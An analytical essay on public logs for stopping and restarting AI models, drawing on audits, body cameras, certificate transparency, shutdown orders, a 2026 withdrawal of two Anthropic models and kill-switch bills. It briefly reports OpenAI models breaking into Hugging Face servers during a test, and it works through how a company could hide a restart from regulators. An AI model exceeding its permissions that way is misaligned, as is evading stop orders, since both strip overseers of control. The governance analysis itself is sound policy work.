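The study itself also warrants some caution. It took place at one hospital, and MedPath's trial registry entry, *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, lists Culbertson's employer, Protenus, as lead sponsor. The article calls the trial nonrandomized although it describes random selection. Its methods section also mentions a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, which appears to be left over from another paper. These problems seem unlikely to account for the gap between 2% and 40%, but an independent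 replication would be useful.

### Random audits in Brazil

Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery in 2003. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend a week or two examining how a town has used federal money. The government then publishes their report online and sends it to prosecutors and the police. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once.

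*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared towns within each audit lottery, some of which had been audited before and some of which were facing their first audit. Both groups had the same odds of being drawn, and chance determined which towns had been audited before. The previously audited towns had about 8% less corruption.

The 8% reduction is much smaller than the hospital effect, but both groups lived under the audit programme, so it measures only the effect of having been audited, not the effect of having audits at all. Corruption also started from a high level, as auditors found that about 30% of the money they examined had not gone where it was meant to. Avis and colleagues found no shift in the type of corruption or in spending that would suggest mayors had learned to hide theft better.

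Their 2016 working paper reports that an audit raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, by 20%, from 2.6% to about 3.1%. In towns with their own judicial district, the increase was 35%. The paper's model attributes 94% of the fall in corruption to penalties other than losing an election, mainly prosecution and damage to reputation. It predicts that raising those penalties by 5% would cut corruption by about 20%. A five-percentage-point increase in the chance that voters find out would cut it by 9% among first-term mayors and by 1% among those who cannot run again. These predictions depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that telling the public is a weak deterrent if nothing else follows.

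News of an audit also had to reach people. For each neighbouring town audited, corruption fell by 7.5% in towns with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in towns with local television, with no detectable effect in towns without local media. A stop log would presumably also need journalists to report on its contents.

The audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as missing paperwork. A threat is less useful against carelessness than against theft, which people can decide not to commit. Bureaucrats under the same audits also did not respond as the mayors did. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found only one short-run improvement among them, in management practices in highly corrupt towns. They call this surprising because the audits remove corrupt politicians from office and the law also threatens bureaucrats with severe penalties.

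Other experiments that Avis and colleagues summarise changed the odds of an audit directly, which is closer to what a log would do. In 2009 the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Indonesia, 24% of the reported spending on village projects was missing. Telling villages that they would certainly be audited cut this by eight percentage points, which left two thirds of the missing money still missing.

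### Police body cameras

Body cameras come closest to a log in one respect, because they record everything in case someone needs it later. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock report on 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., of whom 1,189 were randomly assigned cameras. The trial followed them for at least seven months.

The cameras had no clear effect on use of force or complaints. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could be a modest rise or a modest fall. The estimate for complaints was also a small, statistically insignificant increase. Officers assigned cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos each a year, compared with 14 in the control group.

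Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras. Bystanders' phones may already have had whatever effect cameras can have, but the results were no different at night, when fewer other cameras can record officers. Officers without cameras may have behaved better because they worked alongside officers who had them, but the department's figures showed no general change after the cameras arrived.

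Other studies of body cameras found results similar to Washington's. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel et al., 2016) pooled ten randomised trials and found no average effect on the use of force. A later review of 30 studies, summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, found little effect on most behaviour, but suggested that cameras may reduce force where officers have less freedom to switch them off.

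São Paulo is the main exception. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do Body-worn Cameras Change Police Behavior in Brazil?* estimates that cameras cut deaths from police action by 57% in the precincts that had them, avoiding 104 deaths in fourteen months. The police had far more room to improve, with 867 deaths in the state in 2019 according to *Body Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (2025). The estimate relies on precincts getting cameras at different times, not on random assignment, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the Washington trial. The improvement did not last, and Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025) links a later rise in killings to fading political support for the programme.

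One plausible reason for the weak results elsewhere is that almost nobody watches the recordings. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* argues that cameras can restrain officers only if they believe someone will review the footage, and police forces review a small fraction of it. Software can now review all of it, and several trials have tested whether this changes how officers behave.

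In Aurora, Colorado, a program called Truleo analysed every minute of police body-camera footage. Incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The city had let the contract lapse before these results came out. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on randomized trials in two large agencies. Substandard conduct fell in the agency under a consent decree, a court-supervised reform agreement. In the other, which had no outside oversight, the number of highly professional encounters rose instead.

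The trial in two Arizona police departments was less encouraging. Officers whose footage the software reviewed were more likely to earn high ratings for professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department, but the combined result weakened after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The software also produces the professionalism ratings, so officers could improve them by watching their language without otherwise changing their conduct. Overall, review seems to make recording more effective, but the evidence is thin.

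### Certificate authorities that lost browsers' trust

Certificate authorities are companies that have worked under public logs for years. Browsers punish a serious failure by no longer trusting the company's certificates, which can end the business.

Symantec was once one of the largest certificate authorities. After the logs helped expose its improper certificates, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages during 2018. By then Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

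In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress after public incident reports. Google was therefore punishing the companies both for their mistakes and for how they responded to them. The Stack (2025) reports that Chunghwa wrongly issued 12,911 certificates in 2024 and then resisted revoking them on time, arguing that doing so could crash air traffic control and bring down parts of the power grid. An AI company could make a similar argument against a penalty if hospitals depended on its model.

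The logs also made this penalty easier to impose. Chrome set its cut-off using the dates on the logs' signed promises, so certificates logged by 31 July 2025 kept working and only later ones triggered a warning. Browsers had no way to spare DigiNotar's legitimate customers like this in 2011. A penalty that does less damage to bystanders is more credible because the companies imposing it have less reason to hold back.

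It is much harder to establish whether authorities issue fewer bad certificates because of the logs. There is no reliable count from before the logs, since a bad certificate that nobody noticed left no public record. People found more bad certificates once everyone could search the logs, but the number issued may still have fallen. Browser makers also tightened their rules over the same years and relied on the logs to enforce them. An authority that became more careful may have been responding to the stricter rules, the logs or the fate of Symantec, and these are difficult to separate because each strengthened the others.

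The logs did not deter all improper issuance. Fina CA issued its twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 years after browsers stopped trusting Symantec, and eMudhra's weak keys date from 2025. But both cases look like carelessness, which the Brazilian audits did not reduce either. The certificate record is better evidence that logs make punishment possible than that they prevent deliberate abuse.

### Readers, names and penalties

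| Case | Did anyone look? | Could they name a person? | Did a penalty follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, warned | Software, and the employee knew it | Yes | After the trial | 2% repeated |
| Hospital, not warned | Software, without telling the employee | Yes | After the trial | 40% repeated |
| Audits in Brazil | Auditors, police and prosecutors | Usually the mayor | Sometimes | 8% less corruption |
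| Cameras in Washington | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No clear effect |
| AI review in Aurora | Software, for all footage | Yes | Not reported | 57% fewer incidents |

The hospital trial gives the best evidence that people respond to signs that someone is reading the logs. It changed only the warning, and almost all of the repeat violations disappeared. The evidence that penalties matter comes mainly from the Brazilian study and its model. None of these studies varied whether the record could be tied to a person, so the case for making it traceable is mostly common sense.

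Shared keys are a practical problem for a stop log because each entry identifies only the key that was used. If five people can use the same key, each can blame the other four. The company could give each person a separate key and file a list of the holders with the regulator. The public would not need the names, but an official who signed a stop command would know that the regulator could identify them.

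In *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies*, a survey of systems built on transparency logs, Hicks (2023) argues that publishing information does not by itself lead to sanctions. In Certificate Transparency, for example, only browser makers can act against a misbehaving certificate authority. Hicks also cites research on English local councils, where accountability weakened after the government replaced formal audits with a duty to publish data. Replacing a regulator's inspections with a stop log could have the same effect.

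The hospital result suggests a cheap addition to a stop log. Whenever an entry appears, the monitor could automatically send the key holder and the company's board an acknowledgement naming the official who has read the entry. This would remind people who had not yet abused their keys that officials read the log.

### Fear of blame for a justified stop

An official who expects public criticism may hesitate to order a stop that is needed. The best evidence on this comes from *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers*, for which Magaloni, Melo and Robles (2023) randomly assigned cameras to more than 8,500 police shifts over a year in Rocinha, a large favela in Rio de Janeiro.

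Officers on shifts with cameras carried out 39% fewer stop-and-searches and similar actions. Many residents would have welcomed this, since they reported slaps, threats and searches without cause. But the officers also did less of the work residents wanted, responding to 43% fewer calls and 60% fewer requests in the street.

Officers did not record about half of the incidents they registered, although the rules required them to record. The drop in activity disappeared on shifts when officers generally switched their cameras on. Magaloni and colleagues conclude that many officers avoided residents so that they would not have to record them. Some officers also believed that their commanders had singled them out to be watched. But when supervisors wore cameras, the probability that officers engaged in a registered incident rose by 300%, probably because the supervisors felt pressure to show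 that their teams were working.

The Washington trial found no similar pullback. Arrests for disorderly conduct, over which officers have a lot of discretion, did not change significantly, and neither did the other police activity that the trial measured. The Rocinha results show that people under observation can protect themselves by doing nothing, but the figures are a poor guide to how an AI regulator would behave, because Rocinha is an extreme setting, with armed gangs and deep hostility between residents and police.

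A stop log could encourage this because it records stops and leaves no trace of a failure to stop. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability r that a model is dangerous. Stopping a safe model brings blame B, and failing to stop a dangerous one brings blame C. An official who cares only about blame will stop the model if

r × C > (1 − r) × B, which means r > B / (B + C).

If B and C are equal, the official acts once r, the probability that the danger is real, exceeds 50%. If publication doubles B, the blame for a mistaken stop, and leaves C unchanged, the threshold rises to 67%. Even a 50% threshold is far too high for a severe danger.

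Recording the alarms as well would help restore the balance. If the log showed that the official received a warning at 09:00 and had done nothing by 12:00, inaction would bring blame too, and if C also doubled, the threshold would return to 50%. Another option is to make stopping the default, as OpenAI does when its responders receive an alert about an agent. An official who follows such a rule has less to explain. The committed reason may also reduce hesitation, since the official does not have to defend it in public during the emergency.

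People already leave stop controls unused even when there is no public log, as in many of the incidents that Perez studied. There seems to be no study of whether publicity would make people slower to use them. A company could test this in its emergency drills by telling a random half of the duty officers that their decisions will be published, then comparing how long each group takes to stop the model and how often each group stops a model that was safe.

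## Case reports: shutdown orders that were published, delayed or kept secret

Since 2020, Indian authorities have been legally required to publish every order that cuts off the internet, but most of the states that gave such orders over the next three years did not comply. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, publishes the power level of every commercial reactor daily, and outsiders have little reason to doubt the figures. The difference matters for AI because a government order took two leading models offline in June 2026, and nobody has officially published that order.

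### Internet shutdowns in India

In August 2019 the Indian government cut off phones and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the blackout in the Supreme Court. The government did not give all of its orders even to the court. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided on 10 January 2020, the court held that the authorities must publish all such orders so that people can challenge them. It also ruled out indefinite suspensions and required regular reviews.

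Under rules from 2017, the home secretary of the central government or of a state normally gives the order. The order must state reasons, and a copy must reach a review committee of senior officials by the next working day. Since 2020 an order can last at most 15 days, but officials can sign a new one as the old one ends. The ruling did not create a separate record of restarts, because service can return when an order lapses. In Jammu and Kashmir, fast mobile internet did not fully return until February 2021, eighteen months after the blackout began.

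In a 2023 report, Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation found that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once between January 2020 and December 2022, 127 times in all. Eleven of the 18 had not published their orders, although the court required it. The states ordered 54 of the shutdowns because of protests and 37 to prevent cheating in exams. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that neither of the responsible ministries kept records of shutdowns, so the central government could not have produced this count.

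Everyone in the affected areas lost their connection, so the shutdowns themselves were not secret. But without access to the orders, people did not know who had signed them, why, or under which law, and they needed this information to go to court.

A transparency log would have made the orders easy to count and exposed any that officials had backdated. But a state that does not put an order on its own website would probably not submit it to a log either. The telecom companies carry out the orders, so they could enforce publication by cutting the service at once and restoring it after 24 hours unless the order had appeared in the log. A company whose licence depends on the government might not dare to do this. The same risk applies to AI companies that rely on government contracts.

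The same rule could apply to AI stops. A stop command would take effect immediately but lapse after a day if nobody had logged it. As with restarts, the signer would need more than one log in case one log's operator refused the entry.

### SOP 303 and the secrecy of a procedure

The United States has had a federal procedure for cutting mobile phone service, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), since 2006. It followed the London bombings of July 2005, after which officials in New York switched off service in several road tunnels and confused carriers and other agencies. Bombers can use a mobile phone as a detonator, so cutting the signal may save lives.

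A presidential advisory committee has outlined the procedure. A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's deputy or the Department of Homeland Security can request a shutdown. A federal coordinating centre asks the caller questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, then notifies the carriers. A similar process restores service. The questions and most of the procedure's text are secret, and there appears to be no public record of when anyone has used the procedure or when service returned.

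In August 2011, San Francisco's BART rail system turned off mobile service in some of its stations to hinder a protest. BART acted on its own, but the episode led the Electronic Privacy Information Center to ask DHS for the text of SOP 303, the federal shutdown procedure. A district judge ordered its release in 2013, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in February 2015.

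The case depended on the meaning of "any individual" in US freedom-of-information law, which exempts law-enforcement records if their release could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or safety of "any individual". The district judge thought DHS had to identify the people at risk. The appeals court held that the phrase also covers bystanders near an unexploded bomb, whom nobody can name in advance. It accepted DHS's argument that someone who knew the procedure could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown. It sent the case back to determine whether DHS could release parts of the text separately.

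Digital signatures would weaken the argument about impersonation. Secret questions work like a shared password, so anyone who reads them can try to pass the check. With signed commands, the procedure and the public keys can be published while the private keys stay secret. Even with signatures, publishing the procedure might help an attacker plan around a shutdown.

The court ruled on the shutdown procedure, whereas a log would record each time officials used it. An entry recording that officials had cut service in a tunnel last Tuesday would give a bomber little information beyond what drivers in the tunnel had already noticed. The public could learn from it whether officials were using the power against bombs or against protests. Officials might need to delay publication until the emergency ended.

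### Reactor shutdowns in the United States

Control-room staff or an automatic protection system can shut down a nuclear reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a shutdown. When an operating reactor shuts down unexpectedly, its owner generally has to notify the NRC within four hours. The NRC publishes these reports on its website, along with a daily table of each reactor's output as a percentage of full power. Anyone can see a restart in the table as a rise from zero.

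After a serious failure, the NRC may also have to approve the restart. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. It did not let the plant restart until 1989.

This system works without cryptography. The owner reports the reactor's status and the NRC publishes it, so an owner who wants to hide a restart has to deceive the regulator as well as the public. NRC inspectors work at every plant, and a large reactor sends about 1,000 megawatts into the grid, so grid operators would notice power from a reactor that was supposed to be off. An owner caught hiding a restart could lose its licence. A transparency log would add little beyond protection against the NRC altering tables it had already published.

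In India, the government that issued an internet shutdown order was also responsible for publishing it, and the order took effect whether or not it was published. Nuclear reactor owners, by contrast, cannot hide a restart from their inspectors.

An undisclosed restart of an AI model looks more like the Indian case, because the company controls both the servers and much of the evidence. Daily figures would also be too infrequent to detect it. A reactor takes hours or days to return to full power, but a company could run model A from 22:00 to 06:00 and turn it off before a 07:00 reading.

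### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June 2026. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could access the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays details from a copy that Bloomberg News read.

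The letter gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The government had described this evidence only verbally. Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify the order, but complied.

US export law did not require more openness. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department can "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence, and that the government does not publish these letters. Before June the department had used them fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the official in charge of export controls told a House hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that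 none was required.

Most of what the public learned came from the company, leaks and posts on X.

| Event | Date | How the public found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to restrict both models | 12 June | Anthropic's statement | Hours |
| Wording of the order | 12 June | Bloomberg, from a copy | Four days |
| Mythos 5 cleared for selected institutions | 26 June | Semafor, then Axios, from the letter | Hours |
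| Names of those institutions | 26 June | Not published | Still secret |
| Controls withdrawn | 30 June | Posts by Lutnick and Anthropic | Same day |
| General access begins to return | 1 July | Anthropic's post | Announced a day ahead |

The date of Bloomberg's report comes from PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Even members of Congress seem to have relied on such reports. On 18 June, four of them, from both parties, asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) bases its description of the order on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts". In a legal analysis three days after the order, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein judged the government's authority plausible and the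 facts unclear.

The restart was partial at first. A letter of 26 June allowed more than 100 US institutions, named in an annex, to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The controls ended after 18 days, with a more public announcement. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post on X in which Lutnick refers to the June 12 letter and says that its controls "are withdrawn".

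People would not have heard of the stop any sooner with a log, because Anthropic announced it the same evening. Anthropic had good reason to do so, since it had to explain the outage to its customers and disagreed with the order. The public cannot count on such announcements. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, and a restriction that comes before the general release cuts off no customers who might complain.

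A log would have been more useful for recording the order's terms. An entry on 12 June could have committed the government to an exact scope and a reason, even if the reason stayed sealed. An entry for 26 June would have recorded the partial restart without the need for a leak. Each later change to the list would have needed its own entry, so readers could have seen how often the government revised it. This assumes that someone had a duty to make the entries, but no such duty existed.

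The legal order was enough to make Anthropic act without technical enforcement. The company faced criminal penalties, and its customers would have noticed if it had kept the models available. There is no sign that Anthropic secretly restarted the models, but outsiders had no easy way to check inside the company. Even evidence of internal use would not have proved a breach, because the order covered only foreign nationals and American employees could apparently keep using both models. A public statement that the models were "still stopped" would therefore have been misleading. The accurate statement was that no foreign national had access, which outsiders would have found nearly impossible to check.

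### Thirty records and a refusal

An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their release. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of early access, and "trusted partners" could also use a model before the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details. The executive order did not require the framework to be published.

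Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify, and that companies outside the process cannot know why they were excluded. The two sides reached an agreement in September about producing documents. The administration then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

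The refusal, dated 30 October, came with a list of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

- the framework, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

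The government's grounds include national security, confidential business information and legal advice. The national-security exemption generally requires that a record be classified, but an official seemed to suggest in August that the framework was not, telling reporters, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken loosely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds. In the SOP 303 case, DHS had at least described to a court how disclosure could get people killed.

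Like a log, the list gives the date and type of each record without its contents. But the government compiled it months afterwards, in response to a lawsuit, and nobody outside the government can tell whether a record is missing. Two entries have the same page number. If the government had logged a hash of each message when sending it, the public could have checked the list against dated entries from 25 June to 17 September.

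A stop log would not normally include these messages, since most of them probably concern models that had never been stopped. It would include the framework only if someone chose to publish the rules along with the commands. Whoever sets up a stop log therefore has to decide whether permission to use a model before its release counts as a restart. If it does not, a government could restrict a new model indefinitely without an entry in the log.

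### Three legal texts on stopping AI

The June order led directly to a bill in Congress. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down the two models. The EU AI Act, the US bill and a proposed amendment to a British bill treat stops and restarts quite differently.

| | US AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment NC12 | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
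|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A Secretary of State, once regulations grant the power | The European Commission |
| Who must hear of it | Congress, with no deadline, and users where practicable | Parliament, within seven days | No one besides the provider |
| Rule on restarts | None | A review before a data centre resumes | None |
| Status | In a House committee in late November 2026 | Awaiting consideration by the Commons on 3 June 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

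### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. A version dated 13 July, published by Lieu's office, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

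The bill covers incidents that include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It would probably not have authorised the June stop, because the government feared what people might do with Fable 5, and the bill's list does not clearly include a way around a model's safeguards. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this may leave out the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test.

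After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The Secretary would also report to Congress on the determination behind the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned.

These are real safeguards, and the audit goes further than anything in the June letter as reported. But the bill requires verification only once, after the company confirms that it has complied. Suppose the Secretary orders the company in the invented week to stop model A on Monday at 10:00. The company confirms at noon, and inspectors visit on Tuesday afternoon. At 22:00 that day, the company restarts the model for a few customers. This violates the order, but it could easily go unnoticed because the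 bill doesn't require another inspection or confirmation.

The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, no test for lifting it, and no requirement to tell users or Congress that the model is back. Presumably the Secretary can withdraw an order, as Lutnick did. A company can petition for reconsideration, but only within 48 hours. In the invented week, that deadline passes on Wednesday at 10:00, and the engineers don't repair the fault until Thursday. The company would still have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but that would be a slow and odd way to show that a repair had worked.

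Much of the record would stay private. The bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from federal, state and local disclosure laws, which would cover the company's confirmation. The exemption does not cover the Secretary's order, because the company did not submit it, but the government could still withhold the order on other grounds, as it did with the framework. The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress and does not require its publication.

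A short amendment could connect the bill to a log by requiring public entries for the order, the confirmation and the order's withdrawal. The withdrawal would take effect only once it was logged. The disclosure exemption would not prevent this, since it applies only to nonpublic information.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is enough to deter a small hidden restart. If the company earned $200,000 a day from the secret customers, a 1% chance of being caught and fined the maximum for each day would cancel the gain. But a company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from the model could defy the order openly and pay the maximum fine out of revenue, because it takes in more than $20 million a day before costs. The Attorney General could go to court to stop it, which would probably matter more than the fine. A less obvious weakness is a clause that forgives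 minor violations corrected within 30 days of discovery, which a company caught running a model for one night would probably invoke.

The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it does not, someone will have to reintroduce it in January, when Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that there had been little progress towards federal standards by 19 November, and that the Senate had blocked a separate shutdown bill in September.

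### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause, NC12, for the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and members of several parties support it. Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would let regulations empower a minister to shut down data centres or AI systems that run in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk.

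The minister would have to lay a report before Parliament within seven days, with the direction and the reasons for it, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. This is a much stronger publication rule than the American one, because reports laid before Parliament are normally public. Seven days is still slow for catching abuse. In the invented week, the report on Monday's stop would be due the following Monday, four days after model A officially returns. A log entry would be public within minutes, but it would contain only a hash of the reason. Checking the report against that hash would show whether the minister had changed the explanation during the week.

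NC12 would require regulations to set out what an operator must do before a data centre can resume work, including reporting on the incident and taking measures to prevent a recurrence. Breaking these rules would be an offence. These conditions are close to what the NRC required of Peach Bottom, but the clause mentions only data centres resuming operations, so it might not apply if the minister had stopped one model and left the building running. It also does not say who decides whether the review is good enough. Parliament would hear about the stop but not necessarily about the restart.

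Technical enforcement would fit into NC12 more easily than into the American bill, because regulations under NC12 must cover the equipment needed to comply with a shutdown, secure channels for the minister's orders and regular emergency exercises. A minister could use those regulations to require signed commands and servers that check the log before a restart, though the clause does not require either.

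As of 3 June 2026, the Commons had not yet considered the amendment. Even if both Houses pass it, ministers will have no new power until they make the regulations.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. It can also demand documents and test models. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, but there appears to be no public case of a restriction under Article 93.

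Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish a request or to record when a restriction ends. Customers in Europe would notice a complete withdrawal, as they did in June, but they might not notice a restriction on one feature or one group of users. A log entry would show what the Commission had asked for. The company could submit the entry even if the Commission did not, provided confidentiality rules allowed this.

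A regional withdrawal would also be harder to verify than a full stop. The model could lawfully keep running on the same servers for customers elsewhere, so power meters and "still stopped" statements about particular machines would not show whether it was still available in Europe. The Commission would have to rely on test requests from European accounts.

Like any fixed penalty, the fine only weakly deters a long hidden restart. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days of a company's worldwide revenue. If European sales of the restricted model made up a quarter of that revenue, 44 days of secret sales would bring in enough revenue to cover the maximum fine, even if the Commission were certain to find out eventually.

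## What a public stop log reveals, and ways to reveal less

The US government defended the secrecy of SOP 303 by arguing that publication would help attackers. The same objection applies to a public stop log, because outsiders can draw conclusions from its short entries even if the signer gives no reason.

### What an entry gives away

| What readers learn | Example | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
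| A system exists | The company adds a key for model C, which it has not announced | The company, whose rivals learn of its plans |
| Something went wrong | A stop of model A at 10:00 on a working day | The company, and customers whose own services depend on the model |
| A defence is down | A bank's fraud-detection model has been off since 02:00 | The bank's customers, if thieves read the log |
| Who has authority | Key K1 has signed every command for a year | The official who holds K1 |

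The bank's case is the most worrying because thieves could learn from the log that the internal fraud model is off. They don't use that model, so they would not otherwise know. Customers of model A notice a stop at once and learn little from the log.

Changes to the keys also reveal information. In the invented week, the deputy's key becomes valid on Friday at 09:00. Until then, anyone who reads the log can work out that only one key can restart model A. The log doesn't name the holder, but few people at the company could have that key, and an attacker might threaten or trick them. A revoked key may mean that somebody has left the company or lost a laptop.

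On the web, checking a log can also reveal which sites a user visits. Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017), and *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) still describes it. Readers of a stop log can avoid revealing which entries they are checking by downloading all of them.

### How soon strangers act on a new entry

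Three teams measured how quickly outsiders react to new entries in certificate logs. Each team created websites with random, unguessable names, obtained certificates for them and recorded who visited. Scheitle and colleagues used 11 names (*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, 2018). Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues watched their sites for 200 days (*Certifiably Vulnerable*, 2023). Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis obtained 4,657 certificates over ten weeks and received 1.5 million requests (*Uninvited Guests*).

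| Study | Period | First contact after logging |
|---|---|---|
| Scheitle and colleagues | April–May 2018 | Address lookup after 73–197 seconds, web request after 59 minutes to 19 days |
| Pletinckx and colleagues | March–September 2021 | Address lookup after 23 seconds, web request after 84 seconds |
| Kondracki and colleagues | November 2021–January 2022 | Web request after 5.9 minutes on average, 12 seconds at the earliest |

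Pletinckx and colleagues also set up identical sites whose certificates never entered a log. On IPv6, a range of internet addresses too large to scan in full, the logged site received about 2,700 packets and the unlogged one received none. Lookups surged again whenever the logged site renewed its certificate. The team still considered the extra traffic mild.

Many of these visitors were probably harmless or even helpful. Kondracki and colleagues found that most of the addresses in their data visited only names that imitated well-known brands, which suggests that those addresses belonged to security firms looking for fraudulent sites. But the team also found 105 malicious campaigns, in which groups of related visitors tried things such as stealing data or exploiting known flaws.

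The names also helped outsiders find targets. Scheitle and colleagues noticed that labels such as "cpanel" and "whm" point to the pages administrators use to manage a site. They combined common labels from the logs with known domains and confirmed 18.8 million more names, 17.7 million of which were missing from an existing public list.

An attacker's program can try every new name without understanding it, whereas the fast regulator in the invented example may need half an hour to rule out a false alarm. A stop log should therefore leave out anything that a program can attack directly, such as a machine's network address. This conflicts with "still stopped" statements, which need to name the machines. The officer could give the list of machines to the regulator and publish only a hash of the list combined with a random number.

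Missing entries can be revealing too. Pletinckx and colleagues used an old log to find sites whose owners seemed to have stopped renewing their certificates. About 11 million of the 1.19 billion names they tested still presented an expired certificate, and those sites tended to run older software with more known flaws. If a company's stop log showed no key change or test stop for three years, an attacker might conclude that nobody was looking after the controls.

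### Name redaction on the web

Engineers tried for years to keep some names out of certificate logs. According to *The State of the Redaction Discussion*, the first proposal dates from April 2014. Messeri, in *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis*, shows how the proposals changed, using the name top.secret.example.com:

1. Replace the private parts with question marks, giving ?.?.example.com.
2. Replace each private part with its hash.
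3. Add random data to each private part before hashing it.

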